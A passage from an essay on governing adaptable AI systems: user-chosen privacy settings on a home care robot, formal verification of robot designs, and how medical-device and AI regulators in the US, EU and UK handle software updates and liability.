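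Pressure from relatives is a problem for the third premise. A daughter who pays for the robot can stand beside her mother while her mother "agrees" to share everything. The mother may know what she wants but say something else because she depends on her daughter for shopping and company. The robot can ask again when she is alone. It also helps to hide the settings from relatives, so they can't check what she chose.

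Legal minimums limit the fourth premise, because the operator must keep health data secure even if the user says she doesn't care who reads it. The argument still applies to anything beyond what the law requires.

Even if all four premises hold, a robot that a user has adjusted no longer follows exactly the rules that the company checked. Ten on-off settings produce 1,024 possible rule sets. At half a minute per check, about what LEGOS-SLEEC needed for one system, the company could check them all in eight and a half hours. Twenty settings would take about a year. The company could instead check each new combination when a user selects it, which would delay the change by half a minute. A request in the user's own words is harder to check because somebody first has to translate it into a rule.

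The argument therefore justifies giving the user a menu of settings for her own privacy, the robot's manner and the people it may contact. The robot can match her spoken request to a setting, read that setting back to her and tell her if none fits.

### A test case: "never tell my family"

Suppose a lucid user, alone with her robot, says, "If I fall, never tell my family." Her daughter pays for the robot and has its app on her phone. A rule that the robot should accept requests for more protection at once and question requests for less doesn't settle this case, because the request gives the user more privacy but less safety. She has not refused an ambulance, so the repaired fall rule still applies. A team could test its design on the following situations.

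| Situation | Acceptable response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the request | Read it back, explain its limits and apply it | Treating the request as confusion, or reporting it to the daughter |
| She falls and gets up unhurt | Send the family nothing | An "incident" in the daughter's weekly summary |
| The daughter asks whether her mother has fallen | Say that it does not share health information | Answering "no", or giving this reply only after a fall |
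| She falls and does not respond | Call emergency support, and do not message the family | Delaying the call because of the request |
| She falls while minding her two-year-old grandson and can't get up | Get an adult to the child quickly, even if that means ringing the daughter | Keeping the secret while the child is alone |
| The daughter changes the setting in the app | Reject the change and tell the user | Applying it silently |

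The daughter's question is the easiest to get wrong. After a fall, "no" is a lie, and an evasive answer given only after falls amounts to a "yes". The robot therefore has to give the same evasive answer every day, including before the first fall. The company should make that answer the default for all users, most of whom have nothing to hide.

The grandson is an exception because he can't protect himself and had no part in the request. The robot should explain this exception when the user makes the request, so that she can decide whether to keep looking after him.

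The test can't cover every reason for secrecy. A son who pushes his mother may have told her what to say, and the robot would then be protecting him. Asking her again in private, or having a trained person at the company call her occasionally, gives her a chance to say so, but neither is certain to work.

The daughter can still object that if she had known about twelve falls in a year, she would have moved in before the thirteenth killed her mother. Her mother's death is a serious loss, but it doesn't entitle the daughter to the information. The robot can make sure the mother knows the facts when she decides, for example by telling her once a month how often she has fallen and asking whether she still wants to keep the falls private.

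## Checking and approving a system that changes after deployment

If a home robot adopts its user's settings and its maker retrains its software every few months, it soon differs from the version that was tested. Engineers can check that the design obeys its SLEEC rules before the robot is first used. After that, somebody has to decide which changes need another check and who approves them.

### Proving that a design obeys its rules

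Conformance verification compares the rules with the robot's design, whereas rule checkers only compare rules with one another. In Calinescu and colleagues' account of the home robot, engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and a tool translates the diagram into the process notation that SLEECVAL uses for rules. The design and the rules then both describe sets of event sequences, which software can compare.

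In simplified form, a design $D$ conforms to the rules $R$ if

$$\mathcal{L}(D) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(R) ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(D)$ contains every sequence the design can produce, ignoring events that the rules do not mention, and $\mathcal{L}(R)$ is, as before, the set of sequences that obey the rules. One sequence that belongs to the first set but not the second is a counterexample.

Standard notions of conformance do not distinguish the robot's actions from its ways of perceiving, so a rule about an overheated room could require the robot to take the temperature itself, even though it might get the figure from the heating system. The York method therefore treats measures separately, and its rules constrain what the robot does but not how it gets information.

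Calinescu and colleagues used this check to find the late emergency call by the home robot that put its errand first. The tool compared the design with R3, the original fall rule, and returned this sequence, in which each tick of the model's clock stands for a minute:

| Ticks since the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and, a tick later, starts to fetch ingredients |
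| 0 | The robot detects her on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the errand |
| 5 | It registers that she assents and calls emergency support |

R3 allows four minutes, so the fifth tick breaks it. The repaired rule, R3′, would fail too, because the user assents. Each step looks reasonable, and a tester would have found the fault only by staging a fall in the middle of an errand. The engineers can also see from the sequence where the time went. The robot could save the one tick it needs by asking the user for her answer while it puts the food down.

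If the ticks mark whole minutes on a clock, a design can pass the check and still call nearly a minute late, because two events with four ticks between them can be almost five minutes apart. The counterexample is still a real breach, since two events with five ticks between them are more than four minutes apart. A tick every ten seconds would cut the error to ten seconds, but the software would have more sequences to search.

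### What the proof takes for granted

In the model, the fall happens when the robot's software reports it, so the four minutes start then. If the user falls in the bathroom and the robot takes six minutes to find her, it can call ten minutes after the fall without breaking the rule. The proof depends on many such assumptions, and disruptions and updates can make them false.

| Assumption | Disruption that makes it false | Update that makes it false |
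|---|---|---|
| The robot detects a fall within a minute | The camera lens clouds over | A new vision model overlooks people lying behind furniture |
| The robot can put down its load within a minute | The worktop is full | A new recipe has it draining boiling pasta |
| humanAssents is true only if she said yes | A humming microphone produces stray words | A new speech recogniser invents "okay" more often |

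In each case the proof about the diagram stays correct, but the diagram no longer describes the robot. Stefanakos and colleagues similarly warn that hazard analysis at the design stage loses much of its value if the finished system departs from the design. They also traced many of MammoBot's hazards to timing and misread system states rather than broken parts, so an update that only made the robot's arms respond faster could bring back an old hazard.

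Repeating the check on a revised diagram takes little effort compared with measuring the assumptions again. To be 95% confident that a new recogniser reports a false "yes" less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 answers without an error. Calinescu and colleagues suggest detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, but note that researchers still have to link such simulations formally to the rules. The robot can also test some assumptions while it runs, for example by timing how long it takes to put things down. When an assumption fails, the robot should switch to its fallback, which engineers need to have already verified against the same rules.

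A proof also covers only the requirements that somebody has written down. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verification, and points out that behaviour people find obviously reasonable is very hard to express that way. For example, a robot can meet every written requirement and still ask an injured woman for her assent in the same tone it uses to announce lunch.

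### Approving each change, or a plan for changes

Like a proof, a regulator's approval covers only the system that was examined. The traditional answer is to freeze that system and review each important change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness.

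The newer answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the FDA let manufacturers include such plans for some time before Congress explicitly authorised them in 2022. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 2025. The December 2024 edition lists three parts:

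- The description of modifications specifies each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

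An approved plan is legally binding, although the guidance is not. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. The plan can cover updates that engineers make by hand as well as software that learns on its own. The label should tell users that the device has a plan.

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends the same three parts internationally. The IMDRF is a forum of national medical device regulators, and its principles are not law. The document recommends keeping planned changes within the device's original intended use and that manufacturers assess the effects of those changes both individually and together. It distinguishes global changes, which reach every copy of a device, from local changes, which adapt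 it to a hospital or a patient. Local changes could suit a hospital with unusual scanners or patients, but if 50 hospitals each run their own version, they can't simply pool their results to find a fault.

Adoption of predetermined change control plans is uneven. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the FDA's guidance for devices without AI is still a draft, as is Australia's. The European Commission has proposed adding change plans to EU medical device law. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome this but argue that the plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, not open-ended learning. One of the authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices.

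Most AI medical devices in the United States are still authorised without such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. This count does not show how many of those devices their makers have since updated, or how closely anyone monitors them.

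### One update under a plan

Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans for a scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows a plan in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the approved version with its successor. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The new version adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If lung capacity is missing, the software falls back to the old version, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

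Each version flagged 63 of the 300 patients. Of the 83 patients who had the disease, the old version detected 34 and the new one 37. The plan required the new version's detection rate to be no more than 10 percentage points lower than the old one's, allowing for chance. It was 3.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so the new version passed easily.

The 10-point margin is generous. With a range that wide, a version with a detection rate four points lower would also have passed. If each version were compared only with the one before it, three such updates could lower the rate by 12 points without failing a test. The manufacturer avoided this by comparing the update with the originally approved version, and regulators should require this.

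The test also used the same 300 patients as the original study. This makes the comparison fair, but repeated updates tested on the same patients will gradually come to suit them. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the new model learned from the same group of patients as the old one. The study therefore shows that an update did no detectable harm on older data, but not that the software adapted to any change.

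Change plans also leave out most norms unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Fairness receives some attention, because the FDA asks manufacturers to consider race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease, but public summaries reported race or ethnicity for only 15.5% of the AI devices authorised in 2024. Privacy, empathy and culture receive less attention. The new Fibresolve uses more facts about each patient than the old one, but its tests measure only accuracy. A home robot's maker could probably release an update that made the robot curt with frightened users without asking any medical regulator, because curtness would rarely count as a significant effect on safety. Patients may not hear about an update. IMDRF recommends informing a device's users, but it defines them as the people who interact with the software. Patients whose scans the software reads usually don't interact with it.

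### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so the DAISY triage robot would probably qualify. AI in a medical device also qualifies if an independent body has to assess the device. The requirements might not apply to a home robot that is not a medical device, even if it decides whether to call an ambulance.

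| Duty | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | The provider assesses the risks of such misuse and takes measures against them | The loss of dignity from constant questions meant to prevent misuse |
| Human oversight | The person in charge can understand, override and stop the system, and knows about over-reliance | The wishes of a patient or user who is not the person in charge |
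| Robustness | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its environment, including those that arise from dealing with people | Which norms a backup must keep |
| Substantial modification | The provider repeats the assessment after an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | A change in people's norms while the software stays the same |

The robustness duty matters most for disruptions, but it has a serious gap. A provider can meet it with a backup, and live video to a remote operator is an effective backup for a broken microphone. Data protection law limits that video, but the robustness duty itself gives the provider no reason to prefer a touch screen.

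The Act also allows a kind of change plan, under which future changes that a provider defines and documents during the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the documentation must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in medical device law. A manufacturer may therefore have to judge the same update by two different tests.

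None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Freyer and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed them to August 2028 for medical devices. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emergency triage, Shelby reports a delay from August 2026 to December 2027. The Omnibus also lets the Commission, which has until 2 August 2027 to specify how, limit the duties where sector law protects people equally well.

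Shelby argues that rules of this kind assess whether an AI system is trustworthy but not whether a service can continue without it. British financial regulators address continuity by requiring firms to set the longest disruption to each important service that they could tolerate, and to show that they would stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. An AI that degrades silently would never breach a limit on downtime, so Shelby proposes that firms also define in advance how inaccurate an AI may become before they treat it as failed. Hospitals could set similar limits for errors, breaches of privacy and missed refusals.

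### Driving rules

Cars are mostly exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle law, which builds on UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. When the system reaches its limits, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the signal. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds.

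Under UN Regulation No. 156, a car manufacturer must have a process for deciding whether a software update affects anything the car's approval depends on. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. This approach falls between freezing a system and approving a plan for changing it, and it leaves the first judgement to the manufacturer.

The US federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the safety standards, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Crash reports give little information about an event like the San Francisco power cut, when the main harm was to people waiting for emergency crews. California's newer rules on answering emergency crews and clearing the way for them address this gap.

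Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety standard. This indirectly covers some social norms, since a careful driver makes room for an ambulance. But all these rules focus on collisions and control of the car, and give little guidance on courtesy to a hesitant pedestrian, a passenger left at night in a place that frightens her, or customs that differ between cities.

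### Freezing and adapting

The best argument for freezing a system is that people then use the same version that an independent examiner checked. The proof still applies to the software, the trial tested the model now in use, and a faulty update cannot reach every hospital overnight. People can also learn how a stable system behaves. A MammoBot patient who returns after three years should not find that "stop" now only pauses the arms.

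A model that nobody updates can still fail when the conditions it works in change, though, as happened when almost half of the retinal software's referrals were wrong on a new scanner. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that fixed approval wrongly assumes that a system never changes. Freyer and colleagues say the cost of re-approval often leads manufacturers to sell static models, but do not measure how often.

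An invented example shows when each policy does better. Suppose that a hospital group scans 1,000 patients a month who have some disease, and its AI misses 5% of them. A new scanner raises this to 15%, or 100 more missed patients a month. If a repair is ready but re-approval takes five months, the delay costs 500 missed patients. With a change plan, the repair goes out at once, but suppose that one in ten repairs contains a flaw that a regulator would have caught. If the flaw causes 50 missed patients a month and lasts four months, the average cost is

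$$0.1 \times 50 \times 4 = 20 \text{ patients.}$$

The plan is far better in this case, though the hospital could reduce the harm from waiting by switching the AI off. If the scanner has not changed and an update merely lowers the miss rate from 5% to 4.7%, waiting five months leads to 15 more missed patients, fewer than the 20 that hidden flaws cause on average. Fast approval is therefore more valuable for repairs than for small improvements, which is what the Fibresolve update appears to be.

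Some manufacturers cannot freeze their products, because a device may depend on a language model that another company supplies and changes. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and manufacturers may need to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable only if the monitoring happens and can detect harm in small groups of patients. Detecting such harm takes many months in an ordinary hospital.

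For a home robot, a change plan could cover the perception software but not the rules agreed with the user. Its acceptance criteria could be the assumptions that the conformance proof relies on. The company could then replace the speech recogniser whenever the new one passed the agreed test, including a limit on missed refusals for users with slurred speech. A regulator can judge whether a recogniser works, but the plan would not let the company keep video for longer, because that changes what strangers may see and so needs the user's agreement.

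### Who answers for harm after an approved change

Suppose a hospital's scan-reading AI receives an update under an approved plan. The update passes its test overall but misses more tumours in women over 80, which the test did not reveal because it included few women of that age. An 84-year-old woman is diagnosed late. The manufacturer followed its plan, the regulator approved the plan, the hospital installed the update and a radiologist relied on the result.

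Approval of the plan should not excuse the manufacturer, which chose the change and the test, knew how many women over 80 the test included, and profits from the product. EU law is largely consistent with this. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

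American law may protect the manufacturer more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the highest-risk devices blocks many claims under state law. Courts would have to decide how far that protection extends to a version that the FDA approved only through a plan and never examined. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review, and state-law claims against their manufacturers more often survive. Under either kind of review, a manufacturer that departed from its plan would be in a weaker position.

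Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained the AI on its own patients' data outside the plan could therefore become responsible for it. The proposed reform of EU medical device law could make this division of responsibility less clear. Freyer and colleagues warn that a company might supply software for a hospital to put into service as its own, so that the software reaches patients without the usual assessment. The hospital might then be formally responsible for a model that only the supplier understands.

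The hospital should also answer for what it controls. If it replaced a scanner without telling the manufacturer, or ignored an alarm about falling accuracy, it is partly at fault. The radiologist is hard to blame unless she knew that the update was weak in older women, because she could not compensate for a weakness that the manufacturer had not measured.

These judgements depend on evidence, so the manufacturer and the hospital need to record which version analysed each scan and what test it had passed. A home robot's company needs the same records, and the user's settings at the time. If a user chose not to have her family told about her falls and the company explained the risk, it should not be liable merely because her daughter did not know about a fall. If an update made the robot mishear her refusal, the company should be responsible, even if she had agreed to automatic updates.
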